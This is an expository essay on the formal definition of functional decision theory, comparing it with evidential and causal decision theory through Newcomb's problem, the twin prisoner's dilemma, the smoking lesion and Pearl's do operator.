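# The formal definition of functional decision theory

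## Expected utility, conditioning and intervention

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a rule for determining which action an agent ought to take, given her beliefs and goals. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). They hold that an agent's deliberation computes a mathematical function from her beliefs, goals and observations to her action, and that she should choose the output that would have the best results. In doing so, she should take into account that the same function may also be computed elsewhere, for instance by someone predicting her.

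Most of FDT's formalism predates the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares took the expected utility calculation from decision theory and a method for representing interventions from the study of causation. EDT and CDT combine these parts more simply, so it is easiest to see how they work in those theories.

### The value of an action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when it depends on whether he studies. To value an action properly, he has to weight each outcome by the probability that it would come about if he took that action.

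Yudkowsky and Soares write this as their first equation:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an action from a finite list, o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and x is everything the agent has observed so far. U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ, a number for how much she values it. Utilities are bounded so that the sum is finite. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would obtain if she took action a after observing x. For each action, she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. She then takes the action with the largest total.

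The hooked arrow stands for "if", whose exact meaning is deliberately left open. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1999 that any agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise a sum of this form, but the theorem does not specify how the agent should determine the "if" probabilities. The rival theories use the same sum but determine these probabilities differently.

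Yudkowsky and Soares also restate the equation as a procedure. The agent has a world-model, M, which represents her situation. It could be a full probability distribution or something much looser, such as a collection of beliefs and intuitions. For each action a, she alters M to produce a "hypothetical", written M with a superscript a↪, which represents how the world would look if she took a. She then calculates the expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the action whose hypothetical has the highest expected utility.

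Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hypotheticals from beliefs. They compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which the agent makes from her beliefs, uses to choose an action and then throws away. They also don't take hypotheticals to be possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. In their treatment, a decision theory only has to specify what goes into M and how to get from M to the hypothetical for each action.

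### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the case that most cleanly separates EDT from CDT. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right in 99% of such cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The contents of both boxes are now fixed. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Utility is measured in dollars throughout.

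| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nobody disputes the payoffs. The dispute is over what probability to give "full" when working out the value of each row.

### EDT: "if" as "given that"

Probability theory has a ready-made candidate for the "if", the conditional probability. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. EDT adopts it. The world-model is a probability distribution P, updated on what the agent has observed, and she makes the hypothetical for a by conditioning P on her doing a, just as she would if she had learned it as a piece of news. In symbols:

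EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expected value under P, and the vertical bar means "given". OBS and ACT are the variables for the agent's observation and act, and "argmax" gives the action that maximizes the expression after it.

In Newcomb's problem there is no observation to condition on, so only the act matters. Given that the agent one-boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw it, and box B is full with probability 0.99. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, box B is full with probability only 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. (For one-boxing the text of the 2017 paper prints $999,000. This is a slip. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the correct $990,000 later in the same section, when they do the equivalent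 sum for FDT.)

The calculation assumes the agent gives both acts a nonzero probability beforehand. Conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero, so equation 2 leaves out any act the agent is certain she will not perform. If she is sure she will two-box, she has no hypothetical for one-boxing, so she two-boxes.

Even when a conditional probability is well defined, it may not be what an agent needs to know to make a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, and she is sensible, she probably had a good reason. Perhaps someone nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000, so she may well have done well. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 with her surroundings unchanged, she would have been $99 poorer. Conditioning uses the act as evidence about the circumstances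 that produced it, while the counterfactual question holds those circumstances fixed and changes the act. Defenders of CDT and FDT agree that a choice should rest on a counterfactual question.

### Causal graphs and the do operator

A probability distribution does not contain enough information to answer counterfactual questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) illustrates this in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* with two reports about a barometer. One person observed that it read x, and another set it to x. Conditioning on "the barometer reads x" treats both reports identically, but only the observation helps predict whether a storm is coming. Pearl therefore pairs the distribution P with a graph G that shows the direction of causation, and he calls the pair (P, G) a causal theory.

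In such a graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly causes the second. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Any variable that can be reached from it by following arrows is downstream of it, and no variable is downstream of itself. Each variable with parents has an equation that gives its value in terms of theirs and, if the system is not deterministic, a random disturbance.

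The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates intervention with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat in place, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. An intervention that sets the flame to low replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low", which deletes the arrows into the flame from the gas level and the igniter. The other equations stay the same, and recomputing them gives rare meat. The knob is still on high, because the intervention changes only the flame and what depends on it. Someone who only observed a low flame would instead infer that the knob was on low.

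Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). People sometimes describe the operation as cutting arrows and sometimes as replacing an equation with a constant, but the two descriptions are not quite interchangeable. Makhija (2026) points out in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* that cutting arrows records which variable was set but not its value, so the cut graph is the same for do(A = 0) and do(A = 1). Makhija also gives a computer-checked proof that both procedures leave the same dependencies between variables. The value matters to an agent comparing options, since "one box" and "two boxes" are two values of one variable. She can see from the graph which variables a change could affect, but she needs the equations or probabilities to work out the effect.

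When the model includes probabilities, the operation removes one factor from a product. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models shows how. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency, which she cannot detect. It makes her likely to eat a banana, which she enjoys, and likely to get a migraine, but bananas have no effect on migraines. The probability of any combination of the three is

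P(deficiency) × P(banana | deficiency) × P(migraine | deficiency)

The deficiency has probability 0.2. Bananas and migraines each have probability 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent. If Cheryl conditions on eating a banana, the deficiency becomes much more likely, and the probability of a migraine is about 0.65, against 0.12 if she conditions on not eating one. If she instead applies do(banana), the middle factor disappears, because the deficiency no longer affects whether she eats one. The probability of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whether she sets "banana" to yes or to no.

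Cheryl values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Conditioning gives an expected utility of about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so by EDT's formula she should abstain. Intervening gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so eating is better by exactly 1, the value of the banana. The entry acknowledges a defence of EDT. If Cheryl knows that she is intervening, she should not believe that her deficiency is causing this choice. She should then remove the arrow from the deficiency to the choice in her own model, which makes the two calculations agree.

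*Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern, 2016) uses an example to explain why someone making a choice should follow the arrows only forwards. The football coach Pete Carroll watches the tape of a Super Bowl his team narrowly lost and wonders what would have happened if he had called a run instead of a pass on the last offensive play. He could ask what would have had to go differently earlier in the game for him to call a run. That question is legitimate, but answering it won't help him call better plays. Because he may face a similar situation again, he should hold the situation before the play fixed and trace only the effects of the call.

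### CDT: "if" as an intervention

CDT builds this way of thinking into the choice of action. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the world-model is a pair (P, G) with G a causal graph, and the agent makes the hypothetical for a by intervening on her own act:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

This equation differs from EDT's only in how it treats the act. The agent still conditions on her observation in the ordinary way. She made that observation before acting, so it is not downstream of the act and the intervention cannot change it.

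For Newcomb's problem the causal graph starts from the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. One arrow runs from the predisposition to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the contents of box B together with the act determine the outcome. To evaluate one-boxing, a CDT agent sets ACT to "one box" and cuts the arrow from her predisposition. She then moves forwards from ACT and updates what she meets, which is the outcome and its utility. The prediction and box B do not lie on that route, so they keep whatever probabilities they had. Let p be her probability that box B is full. Then:

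- one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000;
- two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher for every value of p. An agent who is 99% sure that the box is full expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $991,000 from two-boxing, and one who is 99% sure that it is empty expects $10,000 and $11,000. In practice p will be close to zero, because a good predictor can follow this reasoning too, and CDT agents typically leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but answer that the problem rewards irrational behaviour and that a one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes, whatever is in box B.

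CDT can be stated without graphs. Gibbard and Harper stated it in 1978 with probabilities of subjunctive conditionals ("if I were to take one box, box B would be full"). In 1981 David Lewis stated it with a list of hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her act. His formula weights the utility of the act under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the sum with p just given. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, traces the graphical version to a 1994 proposal by Meek and Glymour, and argues that repairing its faults leads back to more or less the theory that Lewis and Brian Skyrms had already given. This matters little for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they chose graphs for being simple and easy to picture, and they rely only on the facts about independence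 that a graph encodes. Any formulation of CDT in which the prediction is causally independent of the act will lead to two-boxing. FDT keeps the do operator but applies it to a variable that stands for the output of the agent's decision function, and the prediction is not independent of that variable.

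## The 2017 equation, symbol by symbol

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT in the fourth equation of their paper:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The equation looks much like the one for CDT, with two differences. The intervention is on a different variable, and the observation x is part of that variable's name, whereas a CDT agent conditions on x.

### What the symbols mean

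V, E, argmax, do, the action a and the observation x mean what they meant in the equations for EDT and CDT. P is again the agent's probability distribution, which includes V, so her goals enter the equation through P. G is the dependency graph, which is like a causal graph except that its arrows also show what varies with the output of a mathematical function.

FDT appears twice, with two meanings. On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the action that the procedure produces, for example "one box". On the right, the underlined FDT is the function node, a variable in the agent's own model that stands for the output of that same procedure. The agent does not need to know its value when she starts. She sets it to each action in turn, calculates the expected utility, and performs the action with the highest result, which is the value of the left-hand side.

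An underlined variable in a name is replaced by its value. If x is 3, for example, then Z followed by an underlined x is the name Z3. The name of the function node therefore contains the agent's actual distribution, graph and observation rather than the letters P, G and x, so an agent who has seen a full box intervenes on a different node from an agent who has seen an empty one. The equation uses x only to select this node and does not condition on OBS = x.

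Because FDT is a function, it returns the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. An agent can still choose at random if one of its observations is a random number, since the function can return different actions for different numbers. *New paper*, the announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors worked, describes this method.

### From "true" to "do"

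Yudkowsky and Soares reach this equation in stages. They begin with a general world-model M and say that an FDT agent intervenes on the variable in M that represents the output of FDT on inputs M and x. CDT's variable ACT represents a physical fact about what the agent's body does. The new variable represents a logical fact about what a function returns. The obvious tool for changing it would be an operation that supposes a logical sentence to be true, and their next version uses one:

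FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

The "true" operator would take any logical sentence and update P to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both were unproved when they wrote.) Finding this probability would require determining how one part of mathematics would change if another part were different. They say it is not clear how to define such an operator.

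The 2017 paper avoids the problem by adding a graph to the inputs. FDT* takes no graph, so its operator has to supply all the information about what depends on what. CDT takes a causal graph as given and leaves the question of how to discover causes to other theories. FDT can do the same, provided that its graph covers logical and mathematical dependence as well as causes. The ordinary do operator is then enough, because it only has to set one variable and recompute whatever is downstream. It never has to handle the twin prime conjecture, since the only sentences in the equation have the form "this function outputs a".

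This makes equation 4 a definite calculation for anyone who has P and G. The problem with "true" remains, but it is now the problem of how to obtain the right graph.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that some functional decision theorists hope to condition on the function's output instead of intervening on it. This evidential version of FDT would need conditional probabilities that make sense when the condition is a false logical sentence, because "the function outputs a" is false for every action except the one the agent takes. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no formal definition that provides such probabilities.

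### A model that names its own function

The equation can look circular because the agent computes the function's output using a variable that stands for that output. The variable's name also contains P, although the variable is part of P.

The agent can safely use the variable because she does not need to know its value. Without knowing the trillionth digit of π, a person can work out what she would win if it were 7. The agent does the same with her own output, and the intervention overrides whatever probability P assigned to it.

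The name is harder, because if P held a complete copy of itself, that copy would hold another copy, and so on without end. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the second recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. In modern terms, it concerns programs that take two inputs, the text of a program and some data. For any such program there is another, e, that takes only the data and does exactly what the first would do if given both the text of e and the same data. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own source code.

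The technique is called quining, and it also works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction word for word, although it contains only a copy of one half of itself and a rule for rebuilding the whole. A world-model can refer to itself in the same way, by storing a partial description of itself and a rule for completing it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the theorem but do not write out the construction for P and G. Since the theorem is about programs, it applies to world-models that have a finite description.

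### One node with several arrows

Informally, an FDT agent changes her function's output everywhere it appears. In the graph, the function has one node, with an arrow to each variable that depends on its output. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows go to the agent's act and the prediction. In a problem with a twin who reasons as she does, they go to her act and the twin's act. Setting the node changes all of these variables together. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), FDT behaves like CDT if the agent's action is the only variable that depends on her decision function, and the theories differ when other variables depend on it too.

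A predictor can depend on the function without running a copy of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) develops FDT for philosophers with a story in which Death predicts which city the agent will be in. Death might simulate her or look her up in an appointment book. If she thinks the book is reliable, she should treat its entry as depending on her function's output.

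However, an accurate prediction does not always justify an arrow. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this draws no arrow from her function node to the prediction and takes both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce a shared function to keep the exposition simple, though they could have said instead that the agent and the predictor depend on each other. They take no position on whether functions exist as abstract objects. The calculation requires only that the prediction be downstream of the node the agent intervenes on.

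### Newcomb's problem

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, the function node replaces the predisposition and has arrows to ACT and to the prediction. The rest of the graph is the same as the CDT agent's. A separate variable, which is "accurate" with probability 0.99, determines whether the prediction matches the function's output.

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the function node to "one box". ACT becomes "one box" with certainty. The prediction is also downstream, so it becomes "one box" with probability 0.99, and box B is full with the same probability. To evaluate two-boxing, she sets the node to "two boxes", and the probability that box B is full falls to 0.01. The expected utilities are:

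- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000;
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. The CDT agent used the same probability that box B was full for both options, but here the probability depends on the option. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

An FDT agent who understands this argument will be almost certain that she is going to one-box, and therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares say this doesn't lead her to take the extra $1,000, because she evaluates two-boxing by considering a hypothetical in which the function has a different output and box B is probably empty. She doesn't add $1,000 to the situation she believes she is in. Her beliefs about the actual box stay the same throughout, and she need not believe that any signal travels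 back in time to the predictor.

### Why the numbers match EDT's

An EDT agent gets the same two totals by conditioning on her act. In this problem the act always matches the function's output, so learning that she one-boxes is the same as learning that the function returned "one box". This doesn't yet explain why conditioning on the function node gives the same result as intervening on it.

Intervening on a variable cuts the arrows that lead into it, and the function node has none. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains why, using a problem in which a brain lesion influences what people do. A function's inputs completely determine its output. A lesion might change which procedure controls someone's behaviour, but it cannot change what a given function returns on given inputs, so it cannot be upstream of the function node. Setting the node therefore has the same effect on everything else as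 conditioning on it.

The operations still differ. An EDT agent who is certain that she will one-box has no hypothetical for two-boxing, but an FDT agent has one because her model specifies what would follow from either output, however improbable she thinks it is.

The results also differ when something other than the function can affect the act. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100, but a cosmic ray might make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is certain that her decision procedure will select the $1, and that the chance of a ray is one in a million. If she conditions on taking the $100, she infers that a ray hit her and expects to lose $900. If she conditions on taking the $1, she expects to gain $1, so an EDT agent with these beliefs takes the $1.

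In an FDT agent's graph, the function node and the ray both have arrows into the act, but the function node has no arrow to the ray. When she sets the node to "$100", the chance of a ray stays at one in a million, and her expected gain is a fraction of a cent below $100. Setting it to "$1" is worth just under $1, so she takes the $100, as a CDT agent does.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent plays against a psychological twin in another room. The two know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, and they can't communicate. The agent's payoffs are:

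| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent treats the probability that the twin cooperates as fixed, finds that defecting is worth $1,000 more, and defects. Her twin does the same, and each receives $1,000.

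An FDT agent's graph has one function node with an arrow to each player's act. If she sets it to "cooperate", both players cooperate and she receives $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she receives $1,000. No setting of the node leads to the other two cells of the table, so she compares only these two outcomes and cooperates.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show how much this result depends on the arrow to the twin. Their two players are programs with identical source code, which compiles into the same decision rule for both. They distinguish two interpretations of an agent intervening on her decision rule. In the first, she changes the physical result of compiling the code on her side. The twin's rule stays the same, because the two rules are connected only through a common cause, the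 source code. In the second, she changes what the code compiles into wherever anyone compiles it, so the twin's rule changes too.

An agent who intervenes on her rule instead of her act still defects if she uses the physical graph. She cooperates only if the graph also places the twin downstream of the rule. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly describe FDT as a relative of CDT that uses logical instead of physical causation. They draw an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's, where Yudkowsky and Soares would draw two arrows from a shared function, but the calculation gives the same result.

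### Levinstein and Soares's version

Levinstein and Soares arrive at nearly the same equation from Lewis's formulation of CDT. That formulation uses "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies what state the world would be in if the agent performed each available act. For FDT, Levinstein and Soares replace the act with the output of the agent's algorithm, so a hypothesis consists of statements of the form "if MyAlgorithm(input) were to output a, the state would be s", one for each a. The input includes the agent's probabilities, utilities and observations.

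Their first formula weights the utility of each result by the probability of such a statement:

U(a) = Σₛ P(MyAlgorithm(t) = a □→ s) · u(o[a, s])

Here t is the input, the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...", and o[a, s] is the outcome of action a in state s. They then make two substitutions. They restrict attention to agents whose algorithm itself complies with FDT, so that the algorithm's name becomes fdt(P, G). (They leave the utilities and observations out of the name because each problem specifies them.) And they replace the boxed arrow with an intervention on a graph. The result is their equation 3:

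U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

The agent performs the action with the highest U. This is the 2017 calculation with the expectation written out as a sum over states. The slogan for it, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," is easily misread as advice to adopt a better algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* clarifies that FDT recommends actions, as EDT and CDT do, and intervenes on the algorithm only to compare them.

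The formula with MyAlgorithm applies to an agent whatever procedure she follows. Equation 4 and its 2020 counterpart assume that she already computes FDT, because they put FDT's own name on the node. Under these equations, an agent who decides in another way would be intervening on a function she does not run.

Levinstein and Soares also generalise their equation to an agent who is unsure which graph is correct. The agent calculates the expected utility under each graph and weights it by her credence in that graph. Suppose she thinks Newcomb's predictor might track her decision function or might look only at her eye colour. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the predictor tracks her function, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if it looks only at eye colour. She should therefore one-box if her credence that it tracks her function is above about 1 in 980. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation has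 a single graph G and does not account for this uncertainty.

### When the three theories agree

Most decisions involve no predictors or twins, and in many of them the choice of theory makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition for agreement in terms of the model. EDT, CDT and FDT give the same answer if every correlation between ACT and another variable exists because ACT causes it. They make one exception, for the correlation between ACT and the function node that determines it. In such a model

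E(V | ACT = a) = E(V | do(ACT = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a))

The first equality holds because the act carries no information about anything except its own effects, so conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same probabilities. The second holds because the function node affects the outcome only through the act. Both conditions normally hold for someone choosing how high to turn up a gas grill.

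The problems described so far break the condition in different places:

| Problem | What depends on the function node | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The act and the prediction | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Both players' acts | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Cosmic ray, when the agent expects to take $1 | The act | $1 | $100 | $100 |

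In the top two rows, the function node affects the outcome through a path that bypasses the agent's act, so CDT and FDT differ. The bottom row has no such path. There, the act is correlated with the ray but does not cause it, so EDT differs from both CDT and FDT.

The condition can mislead when the agent is already certain what she will do. If she gives one-boxing probability 1, ACT never varies in her distribution, so it is not correlated with anything and the condition is literally met. But setting the function node to "two boxes" would still change the prediction, while setting ACT to "two boxes" would not. Applying the condition properly requires checking which arrows the graph contains, or using a distribution that leaves both acts possible.

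### The appeal to Joyce's theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT has the same theoretical foundation as its rivals. They base this claim on Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from axioms. Joyce (1999) explains in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that EDT had long had a good theorem of this kind, due to Ethan Bolker, but CDT had not. Joyce's own theorem takes as basic how probable something is under a supposition and what the agent prefers under a supposition. It leaves open what kind of supposition is involved, so Joyce regards it, "with proper qualifications", as a foundation for both EDT and CDT.

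Arló Costa's *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* quotes Joyce's example of the difference between two kinds of supposition. Was *Hamlet* written if Shakespeare did not write it? Yes, since the play exists and someone must have written it. Would *Hamlet* have been written if Shakespeare had not written it? Probably not. An EDT agent supposes her act in the first way, and a CDT agent in the second. Eva, Shear and Fitelson's *Four Approaches to Supposition* (2021) describes the whole debate between EDT and CDT as a dispute over which kind is relevant to choice.

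Joyce left open which constraints an agent's suppositions must respect, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT is one more way of filling this in. A CDT agent's suppositions must respect causal constraints, and an FDT agent's must respect logical constraints as well. They base this claim on the theorem's generality and do not check whether equation 4 satisfies Joyce's axioms. Even if they are right, the theorem would show only that an FDT agent's preferences can be as orderly as an EDT or CDT agent's, so it gives no reason to prefer FDT.

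Whether they are right depends on what counts as a supposition. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, gives the basic requirements, citing Joyce among others. Supposing a proposition must produce a probability distribution in which that proposition has probability 1, and supposing something the agent is already certain of must change nothing. Arló Costa considers the requirement of probability 1 part of what supposing means, since a person may reject evidence she is offered but cannot suppose something and leave it out of the supposition.

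Inside the model, the intervention in equation 4 meets all three requirements. It yields a probability distribution, gives the function node the chosen value with probability 1, and changes nothing if the node already had that value with certainty.

The theorem fits FDT less well if the thing supposed is an act, as in EDT and CDT. When the agent in the cosmic ray problem sets her function node to "$100", the function's output is certain, but she takes the $100 only with probability 0.999999, because a ray might still interfere. The theorem therefore covers FDT only if we treat the agent's preferences as preferences among outputs. This is harmless in most problems, but it means the axioms are about outputs rather than acts.

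A more serious difficulty is that nearly all of an FDT agent's suppositions are impossible. If her function returns "one box" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, so "it returns two boxes" is a contradiction. Schwarz explicitly sets contradictory suppositions aside. Eva and colleagues treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true, which makes a contradiction the empty set. A probability distribution must give the empty set probability 0, but supposing the contradiction requires giving it probability 1. Arló Costa uses a more general kind of conditional probability that allows impossible suppositions, but it gives every proposition probability 1 on them. An agent who used it would find every outcome equally certain, so she couldn't rank her options.

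Equation 4 avoids this because P is defined over assignments of values to the model's variables, including some that logic rules out. "The function node is set to two boxes" is therefore an ordinary event with consequences in the model. Joyce's theorem can cover FDT if his axioms are reasonable for preferences over such situations, which depends on whether it makes sense to suppose something impossible.

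In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont prove a theorem closer in subject to equation 4. If an agent's preferences among interventions, in Pearl's sense, satisfy certain axioms, an observer can infer the agent's causal beliefs from them. An FDT agent also ranks interventions, so a similar theorem for FDT would let an observer recover her dependency graph from her choices. The theorem would have to cover the arrows from her function node to predictions and to other people's acts, and these arrows do not represent ordinary physical causes.

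## What the agent's world-model must contain

An agent can use Equation 4 only if she already has P and G. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a world-model in general to be quite loose, even an approximate distribution stored in a neural network, but the equation requires more. She has to calculate an expected utility for every option, so P must supply exact probabilities, and G must contain every arrow through which a change in her function's output could affect something she cares about. An FDT agent whose graph lacks the arrow from her function node to the prediction in Newcomb's problem will take both boxes.

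The models in the 2017 paper are very small. In the model for Newcomb's problem, only the predictor's accuracy is left to chance, and simple rules determine everything else once the function node has a value. A realistic model would need a variable for each of the agent's beliefs, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that solving the equation for such a model would be intractable. They study small models because they expect agents who only approximate the three theories to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses.

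### Variables for the outputs of functions

An ordinary probability model has variables for physical facts, such as whether a box is full. An FDT agent's P also needs variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, which should have most of its probability on 7336, though not necessarily all, since the agent may have added wrongly. This variable matters to a decision if something in the world depends on the sum, such as a bet on what a calculator will display.

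In most problems philosophers discuss, only the agent's own function matters. The name of its node includes its inputs, so she needs a separate node for each input that could make a difference. In Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. The agent's graph needs two nodes, one for her function's output on seeing box B full and one for its output on seeing box B empty. The prediction determines what she sees, and that determines which node sets her act. P must give probabilities for the output of the node she is not intervening on, because that node controls what she does in some hypotheticals. Her probabilities for the node she intervenes on don't matter, because the intervention overrides them.

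Function nodes also keep the graph free of loops. Suppose the agent drew an arrow from her act to the prediction because the predictor foresees the act. In the transparent problem, the prediction also affects the act, because she sees what is in the box, so the arrows would form a loop. An agent who took one box only when box B was empty would falsify any prediction of her act. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues propose the general rule that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, which covers what she would do on each observation, and never on the decision itself.

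With several nodes, the agent has to know whether changing one output changes another. In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that her function has a different output in one problem can hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If she can't, she will sometimes choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of choosing a different act in another. Equation 4 doesn't settle this in general, since her other outputs stay fixed unless G connects them to the node she sets.

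Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusions need the world-model to connect different decision nodes. In one example, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym visit at $1,000, and getting fit takes a few dozen visits. A CDT agent always skips, because going today does not make her later selves go. An FDT agent goes, because she sees that next week's decision will be like this week's. But next week's input will include a different date and everything she has seen since, so strictly she has a different node for each week. Setting this week's node affects next week's visit only if an arrow connects the two nodes, or if she treats the two inputs as the same and uses one node for both. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together, and they leave it to future work.

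### Arrows for logical and physical dependence

The arrows of G represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence". Something subjunctively depends on a function if it would be different had the function's output been different. They illustrate this with a scribe in Paris who waits to write down what a calculator displays. If the calculator is adding 6288 and 1048, G should have an arrow from the variable for the sum to the display, and another from the display to what the scribe writes. The first arrow represents a logical dependence and the second an ordinary physical cause. A calculator in Tokyo doing the same sum gets an arrow from the same variable. If both calculators are pink, there is no arrow between their colours, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

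Physical causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so G includes the arrows of a CDT agent's graph and adds others. MacDermott and colleagues compare what each kind of agent needs to know. An EDT agent needs to know only how the variables are correlated. A CDT agent needs to know what would happen if someone intervened on her act. An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if someone intervened on her decision rule, including the logical effects.

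### The smoking lesion problem

The philosopher Brian Skyrms published the smoking lesion problem in 1980. In an imaginary world, smokers often die of lung cancer, but smoking does not cause it. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. An agent who does not know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

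Gibbard and Harper noticed that the smoking lesion problem is Newcomb's problem with the names changed. The lesion replaces the predisposition to two-box, cancer replaces the prediction, and smoking replaces taking both boxes. EDT and CDT agents can therefore reuse their models of Newcomb's problem. The EDT agent refrains from smoking for the same reason she takes one box, and the CDT agent smokes for the same reason she takes two. If an FDT agent reused her model, her function node would have an arrow to cancer. She would calculate an expected value of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she would refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she must draw a different graph, because whether the cancer develops does not depend on what her function outputs. Without that arrow she smokes, although the probabilities and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

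Deleting the arrow is not quite enough, because the model must still explain why people with the lesion smoke more. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses a simple graph in which the decision function is the sole cause of the act. Smoking is then worth $1,000 more than not smoking, as it is for a CDT agent. But the function's inputs determine its output, so the lesion cannot influence who smokes in this graph, and the correlation between the lesion and smoking that makes the problem interesting disappears.

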